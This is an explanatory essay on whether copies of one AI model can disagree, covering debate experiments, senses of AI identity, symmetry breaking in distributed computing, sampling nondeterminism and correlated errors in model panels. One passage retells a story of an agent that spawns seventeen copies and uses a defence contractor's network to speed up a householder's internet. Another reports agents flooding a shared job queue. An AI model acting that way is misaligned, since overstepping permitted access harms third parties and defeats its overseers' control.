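# Can copies of one AI program keep disagreeing with each other?

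## What does it mean for copies of one program to disagree?

An AI collective is a set of running AI processes that can affect each other, or whose outputs someone combines into a single result. Many collectives consist of copies of one program. A developer starts the same language model several times, gives each process a task, and lets the processes read each other's work. These groups can be large. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point to the model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents. Developers often hope that the members will catch each other's mistakes, which can only happen if the members sometimes differ. Whether identical programs can hold different views, and still differ after they have shared them, depends partly on engineering and partly on what counts as a view and what counts as a separate holder of one.

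*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of three copies of one language model, with each copy given the same question. One question is whether a school should stream pupils by ability from age 11, which would raise average results but widen the gap between the top and bottom groups. The permitted answers are "stream" and "do not stream", and neither counts as correct. Suppose two copies answer "stream" and one answers "do not stream". In the next round, each copy receives the question again, its own previous response, and the other two responses with their reasoning, and then answers again. Researchers call this procedure a debate. The three copies may end up unanimous, as nearly all the initially divided groups in the study had by the twelfth round, or one may still disagree.

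Since all three copies run the same program on the same question, it is odd that there was a split at all.

### Weights, context and sampling

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds to an input. Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models Batra and colleagues used, has roughly nine billion of them. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, but it does change the context, which is everything a copy has received or written so far, including instructions, documents, stored memories and messages. The network uses the context to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software picks one token, adds it to the context, and runs the network again, so a text of eleven tokens takes eleven passes through the same weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes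 this process in detail.

Sampling is the step in which the software picks the next token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. Batra and colleagues set it to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and excluded only the least likely tokens. Under those settings, three copies with the same weights and the same question can write different first sentences. Each sentence then becomes part of that copy's context and changes the probabilities for everything after it.

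Temperature 0 removes most but not all of this variety. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the rest to rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition affects the last digits, and that order depends on how many other users' requests the server is handling. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, researchers at the company sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different outputs, which were identical for the first 102 tokens.

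A copy is one running process of a program, with the same code and weights as the other copies. It is not a particular machine. Beckmann and Butlin point out that successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip handles many unrelated conversations at once. The steps of a conversation belong to one copy because they share a context.

### Senses of "the same"

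The three copies in the streaming case are the same program, but calling two systems "the same AI" can also mean several other things. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* distinguishes these meanings, most of which can apply to two systems when the others don't.

| Sense | Two systems are the same if | A case where it comes apart |
|---|---|---|
| Original training run | their weights descend from one pretraining run, the long first phase of training on text | Two teams adjust one model for different jobs: one origin, two sets of weights |
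| Weights | every weight is identical | Two copies solve different parts of a mathematics problem: same weights, different contexts |
| Context | they work from the same text | Models from two companies take turns writing one transcript: same context, different weights |
| Memory | they can read and write one store of notes | Two copies in separate conversations use one notebook: different contexts, one memory |
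| Reward | training scores them on the same outcome | One model plays a red, a blue and a green player, each with its own score: same weights and context, different rewards |
| Role | training put them in the same kind of situation, and the model can tell which kind it is in | Some copies write code and others criticise it: same weights, different roles |

The three copies that Batra and colleagues ran have the same weights and role throughout. Their contexts start out identical, as do the internal values the network computes from them. Both diverge at the first token on which the random draws differ. Exchanging responses then restores most of the shared context. In the second round, all three contexts contain the same question and the same three responses, and the main remaining difference is which response is labelled as the copy's own. A debate among copies therefore also makes the copies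 more alike, regardless of the quality of their arguments.

### The Pando problem

If sameness has so many senses, it is not obvious how many parties a disagreement has. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that the trouble comes from thinking about AI in ways that suit humans. When Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, nobody needed to ask whether the climber was his body, his mind or his motives, because in a human these always go together. It is harder to say what counts as an individual plant. Pando, an aspen in Utah, has around 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Each trunk is in a sense an individual, because someone can fell it without harming the others, yet by some estimates the whole grove is the largest organism on Earth.

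Kulveit thinks AI systems are at least as strange as Pando. "One AI" may mean a single conversation, which develops its own personality as it goes on. It may mean the weights, and so every conversation that runs on them, or a model family that keeps its name and manner through many updates. It may also mean a persona, the character that a model plays, such as the helpful assistant Claude. Personas and weights do not match one to one. The weights that support Claude could also support a sneaky character, whom Kulveit names Fraud, and Kulveit expects that developers could recreate Claude on another model if they had enough text to train it on. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) adds that two agents can express the same persona while they build up different memories.

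How we describe the 2–1 split depends on what we count as an individual. If we count the weights, one model answered the same question inconsistently, whereas if we count conversations, three parties disagreed. Kulveit advises checking whether a conclusion still holds under a different assumption about individuality, and many claims about AI "changing its mind" or "arguing with itself" would not. Counting running processes is practical here, whatever its metaphysical standing, because an experimenter can see where each process begins and ends and record its answers.

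A model's own opinion about how many of it there are is weak evidence, because training seems to change it easily. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five models that another deployment existed with the same weights, context, objective and preferences, and asked each model whether that deployment was itself. Fewer than 1% of the answers were yes. Hao and Ho then trained versions of the models on 1,200 short dialogues that defined "I" in a particular way. Versions that had learned "I am my weights" said yes 70% of the time, compared with 83% for "I am my preferences" and 0% for "I am this running process".

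### Beliefs, goals and voiced positions

The word "disagree" is similarly loose, because philosophers dispute whether a language model has beliefs at all. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss the illusionist position that the characters models play are projections in the user's mind and have no mental states. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, prefers to speak of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and attributes them to the thread of a conversation and its memory. A functional reading is enough for studying collectives. In this sense, a copy has a belief if treating it as having that belief helps predict what it will do.

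On that reading, the lone "do not stream" could have three explanations. The copy may expect streaming to harm weaker pupils more than the other copies expect, which is a difference of belief. It may accept the same forecast but give more weight to equality, which is a difference of goals or values. Or it may have the same beliefs and values as the others, and have answered "do not stream" only because it was instructed to argue that side or because the random draw happened to produce that answer.

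Three copies with the same leaning will often split 2–1 by chance. If each copy independently answers "stream" with probability p, the chance of a split is 3p(1 − p), which is 63% for p = 0.7 and 27% for p = 0.9. To find out whether the third copy has a view of its own, an experimenter would have to run it again from the same context, rephrase the question, or give it a task in which the view should make a difference. If it says "stream" on seven runs out of ten, like the others, its "do not stream" was only a voiced position.

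The kind of disagreement affects whether contact between copies can resolve it. New evidence can remove a difference of belief, but not necessarily a difference of goals, since two parties can agree on every fact and still want different outcomes. A position that came from a random draw may disappear on a second draw, without any persuasion.

### Four tests of disagreement

These ambiguities suggest four questions to put to any report that copies of a program disagree.

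Discussion can preserve or remove a difference between copies only if they differed before they had any contact. That initial difference can be tiny. In an experiment in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct running at temperature 0 disagreed on only 67 of 4,900 questions from an exam-style benchmark, too few for the planned analysis of how copies influence each other.

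Disagreement between copies is lasting if their positions still differ after they have read each other's answers and reasons. When a copy changes its answer after contact, the contact may not be the cause, because copies also change their answers when they reconsider alone. In the same work, the model Qwen3-Plus changed its answer in 74% of cases when it reconsidered alone and in 48% when it saw only its peers' positions. Batra and colleagues therefore use a reflection control, a comparison run in which each copy reconsiders for the same number of rounds without seeing the others. Only the difference between the two runs is an effect of contact. Part of that difference may be conformity, which means moving to the majority's answer because it is the majority's.

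A difference should also show in the copy's answer, not just in its tone. A copy told to be a sceptic may fill its response with doubts and then pick the same option as everyone else. Batra and colleagues guard against this by using only questions with a fixed set of options or a numerical answer, so that they can read off each copy's decision after every round. This method misses differences that lie entirely in the reasoning. Wang and Yang (2026) argue in *The Consistency Illusion* that agreement on answers after a debate can hide reasoning that does not match, and they found copies that gave no identifiable reasoning steps once the debate was over. Answers are the better measure of whether a collective is divided on what to do, but matching answers are poor evidence that its members share the same reasons.

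Finally, it matters whether the disagreement affects what the collective does. That depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the members' separate judgments into one output. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) analyzes simple majority voting. If s out of k members vote yes, with k odd, the margin is |2s − k|, and replacing one ballot can change the outcome only when the margin is 1. Among three copies, every split on a yes-or-no question has a margin of 1. Among seven, a 4–3 vote also has a margin of 1, but in a 5–2 vote the result would stand even if either dissenter switched sides or had their ballot replaced with a random one.

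Outvoted dissent may still be a useful warning that the majority is wrong. Shu had seven judges assess 600 pieces of computer code, and before any discussion the majority was right on 65.3% of the 98 closest votes and on 85.5% of the rest. A collective that acts on the majority verdict and discards the vote count loses this information. The judges ran on seven different models, however, so the figures may not hold for copies of one.

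### One point of view, or several

Arbel and colleagues open with a story about an AI agent that offers to speed up a householder's slow internet connection. The householder agrees, and the agent makes seventeen copies of itself, which work on the problem together with models from other companies. Three months later, federal agents arrive because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The story brings out two conflicting intuitions, that the eighteen processes were one agent because they started out identical, and that they were eighteen agents because each had its own task and memory.

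The argument for counting copies as a single agent starts from their shared weights. Given the same context, two copies assign the same probabilities to every possible next word, apart from rounding. Any difference between them must then come from chance or from information that only one of them has, and neither looks like a difference of outlook. Kulveit suggests trying to make your two hands fence, with a toothpick in each. A real fight is very hard to have, though easy to stage, because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about the left.

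The case for several minds is that copies are not connected the way one person's two hands are. Beckmann and Butlin calculate that when the model Llama 3 70B predicts the token after the first hundred, it draws on 64,000 separate streams of internal information from earlier in the text. Those streams all lie within one conversation, whereas copies that message each other exchange only words. Sharing a program need not give copies one point of view, just as sharing a genome does not give identical twins one. Jonathan Birch, whose objection Beckmann and Butlin try to answer, would say that even a single conversation is too loosely connected to contain a lasting mind, but that would not support the case for one big mind either.

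The comparison with twins fails in one respect. A twin's history changes the twin's brain and can't be handed to anyone else, but as long as the weights stay fixed, a copy's history is text, perhaps with some images or files. A developer who gives all of it to a fresh process gets a second copy with the same leanings. In practice, copies rarely share that much. They exchange an answer and a few paragraphs of reasons, but not the documents, notes and earlier conversations that led there. The three copies in the streaming case had almost no unshared history, since they began with one short question and had seen each other's responses by the second round. Copies that have spent a week on different files are much more like twins.

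## What can make identical programs behave differently?

The three copies in the streaming debate began with the same weights and the same question, and they diverged only when the software drew different tokens for them. Without those draws, and ignoring rounding, all three would have written the same answer in every round. Long before language models existed, computer scientists proved a general version of this claim in distributed computing, the study of processes that run separately and coordinate by sending messages. One standard problem in the field is leader election, in which exactly one process must end with the output "leader" and all the others with "not leader". This is a good test for identical processes because it requires the smallest possible difference between them.

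### The symmetry lemma

Suppose all the processes in a network run the same deterministic program, so a process's state (everything in its memory) and its incoming messages determine what it does next. Time is divided into rounds, and in each one every process sends messages to its neighbours, reads the messages it receives, and moves to a new state.

Two processes are equivalent if they run the same code and every neighbour of one corresponds to an equivalent neighbour of the other. In a ring of processes with the same code, all of them are equivalent. According to a lemma in Aspnes's *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020), if equivalent processes start in the same state, the system can run so that they are still in the same state after every round.

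The proof is by induction. Before the first round, equivalent processes have the same state by assumption. Suppose this still holds after t rounds, and take two equivalent processes, p and q. They have the same state, and each neighbour of p has the same state as the corresponding neighbour of q. A process's messages depend only on its state, so p and q receive the same messages in round t + 1. Since they also run the same code from the same state, they move to the same new state. Equivalent processes therefore have the same state after t + 1 rounds, and so after any number of rounds.

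This argument applies however sophisticated the program is, from a three-line script to a neural network with a trillion weights. It assumes that the processes act in lockstep. In a real network, one machine may run ahead of another, but a designer who wants a guaranteed result has to allow for the case where they stay in lockstep.

### A ring of four

Four processes, A, B, C and D, are arranged clockwise in a ring. The letters are for the reader, and no process has access to its own. Each process starts with the number 5 and follows the same rule. It sends its number to the next process clockwise. If the number it receives is smaller than its own, it declares itself leader. Otherwise, it adds the received number to its own.

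In round 1, every process sends 5 and receives 5. A process declares itself leader only if the number it receives is smaller than its own, so none does, and all four now hold 10. They hold 20 after round 2 and 40 after round 3, and the numbers keep doubling without any process becoming leader. If the rule instead required the received number to be smaller than or equal to the process's own, all four would declare themselves leader in round 1. Any other deterministic program fails too, because when four processes are in the same state, either all of them become leaders or none do.

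The impossibility result goes back to Angluin's *Local and Global Properties in Networks of Processors* (1980). In her argument, as Itai and Rodeh retell it in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, only processes on opposite sides of the four-process ring have to stay in the same state. A scheduler might run one process at a time, letting each read its neighbours' states on its turn. A runs first, then C. Both have B and D as neighbours, and neither of those has run yet, so A and C end in the same state. B and D run next, and because A and C match, B and D also end in the same state. A and B may now differ, but A still matches C and B still matches D, so if one process becomes leader, the opposite one does too.

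Boldi, Shammah and colleagues explain in *Symmetry Breaking in Anonymous Networks* that, by Angluin's theorem, no deterministic method can elect a leader on a ring with a composite number of identical processes. When the number is prime, the processes don't fall into matching groups as they do on composite rings, and Burns and Pachl later found a method that works if the processes run one at a time. If they run in lockstep, no ring of two or more identical processes can elect a leader deterministically.

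### What breaks the symmetry

Identical programs can diverge only if an assumption of the proof fails. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker, 2021) defines a process's knowledge as starting with its input and growing each round by its new random bits and the messages it has just received. Two processes with the same code can act differently only if their knowledge differs.

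The simplest remedy is to give each process a unique identifier. Suppose A, B, C and D have the numbers 3, 7, 2 and 5. In an algorithm due to Le Lann, Chang and Roberts, each process sends its number clockwise and then forwards only numbers larger than any it has seen. In round 1, B discards the 3 from A, and D discards the 2 from C. In round 2, B discards the 5 forwarded by A. Only the 7 is still being forwarded, and when it returns to B in round 4, B declares itself leader. The identifiers can be arbitrary, as long as the program treats different numbers differently.

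Private random choices can also make identical programs behave differently. Itai and Rodeh designed a way for n identical processes in a ring to elect a leader using only such choices to tell them apart. All the processes start out active. In each phase, every active process becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number still active, and each candidate sends a token around the ring so that every process can count the candidates. If there is one candidate, it becomes leader. If there are several, only they stay active, and if there are none, the active processes repeat the phase. On a ring of four, the chance of exactly one candidate in the first phase is 4 × 1/4 × (3/4)³, or about 42%. As the ring grows, the average number of phases approaches 2.44.

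However, Aspnes points out that no election can be guaranteed to finish by a fixed round, because it would then have to finish even if all the processes happened to get the same coin flips, which the lemma rules out. The processes also need information about the size of the ring. Otherwise, in a ring of eight, the flips in one half could happen to match those in the other half for long enough that two processes each conclude they have won an election among four.

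Different inputs break the symmetry only to the extent that they are arranged asymmetrically. If A has input 1 and the others have 0, A can become leader. If the inputs alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 around the ring, A and C have the same input and matching neighbours, as do B and D. The lemma then applies to each pair, so the four processes can hold two different positions but cannot choose a single leader.

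A process's place in the network can affect its behaviour just as an input can. In a row of three, the middle process has two neighbours and the others have one. But position matters only through the information a process can get by exchanging messages with its neighbours, and they with theirs, and two processes in different places may get exactly the same information. Boldi and colleagues drew a network with one vertex unlike all the others, and proved that no deterministic algorithm can elect a leader there.

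Timing can also separate identical processes. Running two of them one at a time is enough, because the second sees that its neighbour has already changed. Miller, Pelc and Yadav (2020), in *Deterministic Leader Election in Anonymous Radio Networks*, studied a harder case, in which identical radio nodes cannot receive while they transmit. If all the nodes wake in the same round, they always transmit together or listen together, so no message gets through. If one of two nodes wakes earlier, it can transmit while the other listens, and their histories differ from then on. Miller and colleagues found an efficient test for which patterns of wake-up times allow the nodes to elect a leader. The test groups nodes by their history so far and keeps splitting the groups until one has a single member or no group can be split further. They also proved that no single program can elect a leader for every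 pattern that passes the test, even with only four nodes.

### When processes share their randomness

Itai and Rodeh assumed that every process has its own source of random numbers, but real machines often don't. Fraigniaud and colleagues cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same SSH keys, which protect remote logins and are meant to be random. They therefore asked what happens when groups of processes receive identical random bits.

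In the main case, every process has a private channel to every other. Each process numbers its own channels arbitrarily, so channel 1 may lead to different places for different processes. Processes that share a source of randomness form a group. If the greatest common divisor of the group sizes is 1, the processes can elect a leader under every numbering of the channels, with a probability of success that approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. If the divisor is greater than 1, there is at least one numbering under which they can never elect a leader.

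Five processes in groups of 2 and 3 meet the condition. Once the random bits have revealed the two groups, each member of the pair sends a pairing request to a member of the trio. Both senders draw the same random number, but they number their channels separately, so their requests may reach different members. If both requests reach the same member, it accepts the one on its lowest-numbered channel and the other sender tries again. When both members of the pair have partners, the one member of the trio left without a partner becomes the leader. For other group sizes, the processes repeat the matching on what is left over, just as Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor repeats a subtraction.

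Six processes in groups of 2 and 4 do not meet this condition, since the greatest common divisor of 2 and 4 is 2. Matching the pair with two members of the larger group leaves two processes instead of a single leader. No other method can guarantee a single leader either. The six can be split into two halves, each with one process from the pair and two from the group of four, so that every process has a double in the other half that uses the same random source. The channels can be numbered so that if channel 1 leads from a process to some neighbour, channel 1 leads from its double to that neighbour's double, and likewise for the other channels. Doubles then receive the same random bits and the same messages in every round. By the induction from the symmetry lemma, they stay identical, so if one process becomes a leader, its double does too.

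The condition is stricter if the processes communicate only through a shared board, where all of them read the same unsigned messages. A leader can emerge only if some source of random bits serves exactly one process, because nothing distinguishes two processes that receive the same bits and read the same board. Groups of 2 and 3 fail this condition.

### Keeping replicas identical

Engineers often want copies of a program to stay in agreement. If a bank keeps its accounts on one server, it loses access to them when that server fails. To avoid this, it can run the same program on several servers, called replicas. The standard design, a replicated state machine, relies on the induction proof. Every replica starts in the same state, runs the same deterministic program, and receives the same commands in the same order, so every replica reaches the same state after each command.

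Replicas must process the same commands in the same order to stay identical. Suppose an account holds £100 and two commands arrive, one to deposit £50 and one to add 10% interest. A replica that processes the deposit first ends with £165, and one that adds the interest first ends with £160. To prevent this, the servers run an agreement protocol, such as Paxos, that fixes one numbered list of commands for all of them even if some servers crash. Programmers also have to keep commands from depending on anything that could differ between machines. If a command needs the current time or a random number, one server can obtain the value and write it into the list, and the other replicas use that value instead of producing their own.

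### The same causes in language models

For a copy of a language model, the weights and software correspond to a program's code, and the context corresponds to its state. A developer who wants copies to stay identical can treat them like replicas in a distributed system, giving them the same inputs in the same order and removing any randomness. A developer who wants them to differ can use the methods that computers use to elect a leader among themselves, such as giving each copy a unique identifier or its own random numbers.

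Random sampling can make identical copies behave differently, but only if they draw their random numbers separately. The software computes these numbers by a fixed formula from a starting number, called the seed. Copies with the same context and the same seed will therefore draw the same tokens at any temperature, apart from differences caused by rounding. If five copies with identical instructions run in lockstep on two seeds, and read each other only through one unlabelled transcript, they can never hold more than two different positions at once, however long they talk.

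A role label such as "you are reviewer 2" works as an identifier. It changes the context and so the probabilities of the words that follow, which can make two copies respond differently even at temperature 0. Whether a role prompt gives a copy a lasting viewpoint is a separate question. Copies also have different inputs if they receive different documents, or the same documents in a different order. A copy's place in the network corresponds to which copies it reads and which read it. Timing matters when a fast copy posts its answer before a slow one starts writing, because the slow copy's context then includes that answer.

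The numerical differences that remain at temperature 0 are a less obvious cause. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured them by running four models on 12 hardware set-ups, which combined two types of graphics processor, two or four processors, and three batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together). On 500 mathematics problems, one model, a 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1, produced diverging texts for more than 90% when it calculated in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but for only 2.2% in the more precise 32-bit format.

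Tiny rounding errors can change which token a model picks when two are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one set-up, but under another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The effect was greatest in models that write out long reasoning before they answer, because a longer text contains more near-ties and an early change can affect more of the text that follows. On a 30-question mathematics competition, the DeepSeek model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups.

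This behaviour is consistent with the lemma because the inputs differ. Thinking Machines points out that the server is deterministic if it receives the same set of requests from all its users. Two copies may therefore diverge because of other users' requests, which neither copy has access to. When the company's researchers rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 runs of their test request gave the same text. The new software was slower. In a separate test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 with an improved version of it.

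A divergence between copies can be minor. In the original test, which asked for information about the physicist Richard Feynman, the answers first diverged at his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so the copies differed only in wording at that point. On the 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the DeepSeek model's texts diverged, but its overall accuracy had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point.

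The symmetry lemma applies to any difference in state, so it does not separate copies that hold different views from copies that word the same view differently. After an election, for example, the processes have different outputs, but they can all agree on who won. The lemma also does not predict how often copies will differ once they can. If a model gives one answer with 99.9% probability, a hundred copies with separate seeds will still be unanimous about nine times in ten. We can only find out how much real models' answers vary by measuring them.

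## How varied are the answers of copies that never communicate?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently had groups of agents (copies of a model that can use software tools as well as write text) build a fantasy game together. In an early version of the test, 30 agents on one model started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports this and similar coincidences. In a writers' workshop where agents got no guidance on subject matter, several agents in several separate runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each member of another group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. Those agents could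 communicate, so contact may explain some of the similarity, but it can't explain why the same story title turned up in separate runs.

Anthropic argues that only three things separate one agent from another: its context, its scaffolding (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) and the model itself. If all three are the same or similar, agents will act alike even when they have a huge number of options, and if one makes a bad decision, many others probably will too. In a test where agents shared a job queue with limited capacity, many of them set up programs to send rapid automatic requests. There were so many requests that in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude, but it still expects agents in the same situation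 to behave much more alike than humans would.

We can't tell from these anecdotes how much variety a second or a hundredth copy adds. To measure that, we need a way to count distinct opinions rather than copies.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for asking many voters goes back to the jury theorem that the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Every member has the same probability p of voting correctly, p is greater than 1/2, and the votes are independent, so learning whether one member is right gives no information about the others. Under these assumptions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1. If p is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, about 75% in a group of 11,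 and about 98% in a group of 101.

The last part of the theorem follows from the law of large numbers. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near p. Because p is above one half, the share is eventually above one half too.

Copies that never communicate can still fail the independence condition, because a common cause can lead them to the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, describes inferring independence from a lack of communication as a tempting mistake. Jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses and learned the same concepts. If one juror gets the verdict wrong, it becomes more likely that a witness was misleading, and therefore that other jurors are wrong too. Copies of a model have a much stronger common cause, since they share every weight, so a misconception that one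 copy acquired in training is in all of them.

### Effective independent votes

The correlation between two members' errors, ρ, measures how far they go wrong together. It is 0 if one member's error gives no information about the other's, and 1 if they are always right or wrong on the same questions. Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and the statistician Leslie Kish gave the standard correction. The number of effective independent votes in a group of n members is

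n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to repeated answers from one model and gives a short proof. Each copy scores 1 if it is right, which has probability s, and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance s(1 − s), and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of copies adds a covariance of ρs(1 − s), where ρ is the correlation between two copies' scores. The total number of correct answers therefore has variance ns(1 − s)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], and dividing by n² gives the variance of the share of correct answers. For n_eff independent voters, that variance would be s(1 − s)/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the formula, n_eff = n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

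With ρ = 0.3, the denominator for 100 copies is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so they count as about 3.3 independent votes. Ten copies already count as 2.7, and a thousand count as 3.33. As n grows, n_eff approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is 3⅓.

Copies with separate random numbers can still give correlated answers because the same questions are hard for all of them. Once Bay and Yearick had allowed for a question's difficulty, they found almost no dependence between repeated answers to it.

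Suppose copies of a model answer two-option questions, and each copy has a 95% chance of being right on half of them and a 45% chance on the other half. One copy is then right 70% of the time overall. The variance of the two success rates is 0.25² = 0.0625, and dividing it by 0.7 × 0.3 gives a ρ of about 0.3, as in the case of the 100 copies. On the easier half, a majority vote of 101 copies is almost always right. On the harder half, each copy is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so the majority is wrong 84% of the time. Overall, the majority is right on about 58% of the questions, which is worse than a single copy, and with 1,001 copies it is right on only 50%.

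Condorcet's theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that voters are both independent and more often right than wrong. The copies are independent on any single question, but on half of the questions they are more often wrong than right. If we average over all the questions, they are right more often than not, but they are no longer independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann find the same conflict between the two assumptions in human juries.

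The example also shows that n_eff doesn't measure whether a majority vote will be right. If the success rate on the harder questions were 55% instead of 45%, the copies would still be correlated (ρ would be about 0.2), but a majority vote among enough copies would be right on nearly every question. This is because a vote among copies converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. Bay and Yearick point out that the formula is exact only for how precisely a group's answers measure the model's accuracy.

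### Measurements on copies of one model

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) measured ρ directly in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They ran each of four small models repeatedly, in separate runs, on the same two-option questions from a test built around common misconceptions. Errors by copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. At 0.68, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent votes.

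Copies of Llama also bet on the answers in a simulated market, where each copy could see the current price and so had a little information about the others. Groups of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies had between 1.4 and 1.5 effective votes, and no group was more accurate than one copy working alone. The questions may exaggerate the effect because they concern popular misconceptions, the sort of error that every copy will have learned.

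Part of the correlation comes from preference training, which developers do after the first long phase of training on text. They show the model pairs of responses and adjust its weights to make the preferred one more likely. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this step. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a version with 8 billion weights and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The training also raised the larger version's accuracy from 68% to 78%, but it made additional copies less useful.

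Errors are a narrow measure of variety, because many questions have no correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of the kind people send to chatbots, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They collected 50 responses to each request from each model, at a temperature of 1.0. They used a separate model to convert each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored the similarity of pairs of responses, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, one model's 50 responses to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

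Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight models on average, although a single model could have supplied all 50. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly called it a river, while a smaller group called it a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* that responses to different requests are a poor baseline for judging this similarity, because they have no topic in common and will always look dissimilar. They instead measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Much of the similarity that Jiang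 and colleagues measured may therefore come from the shared request. That does not explain all of it, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

Jiang and colleagues also did not measure how much people's answers to the same requests vary. People might compare time to a river almost as often as language models do, since the comparison is at least as old as Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to a few requests but abandoned the comparison because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

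The two groups agree that answers are concentrated. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models, and 80.5% used a river. Most of the rest used various rarer images, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle, and many responses offered more than one image. If each copy had an 80% chance of writing only about a river, three copies would all do so about half the time, but about twenty of a hundred copies would offer something else. Adding copies can therefore turn up rare ideas even when it hardly increases the number of effective votes, though someone still has to recognize which of those ideas are good.

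### Do different models make different mistakes?

Replacing the copies with a mixed panel, whose members run on different models, reduces the correlation. In the experiment by Begin and colleagues, it fell from 0.68 between copies of one model to 0.40 between different models. This raises the number of effective votes in a panel of ten from 1.4 to 2.2, which is a real but small gain.

Different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

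Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their developers and designs differed. This makes it harder to assemble an independent panel from the best available models, because their remaining mistakes overlap most.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of AI judges. Nine models from seven families each judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. At that level, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and a panel of any size is limited to about 2.6.

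All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that a majority of independent judges with the same individual records would have been right about 94% of the time. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time.

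Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel had only 2.67 effective votes. Rewording the instructions or changing the temperature made almost no difference. Ten humans would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, by a rough estimate from the annotators' pooled answers, so people share errors too, though less than these models do.

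In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges' developers were therefore a poor guide to their independence. Model family mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judging set-ups checked labels for online shopping. The correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 set-ups amounted to about 2.6 effective votes.

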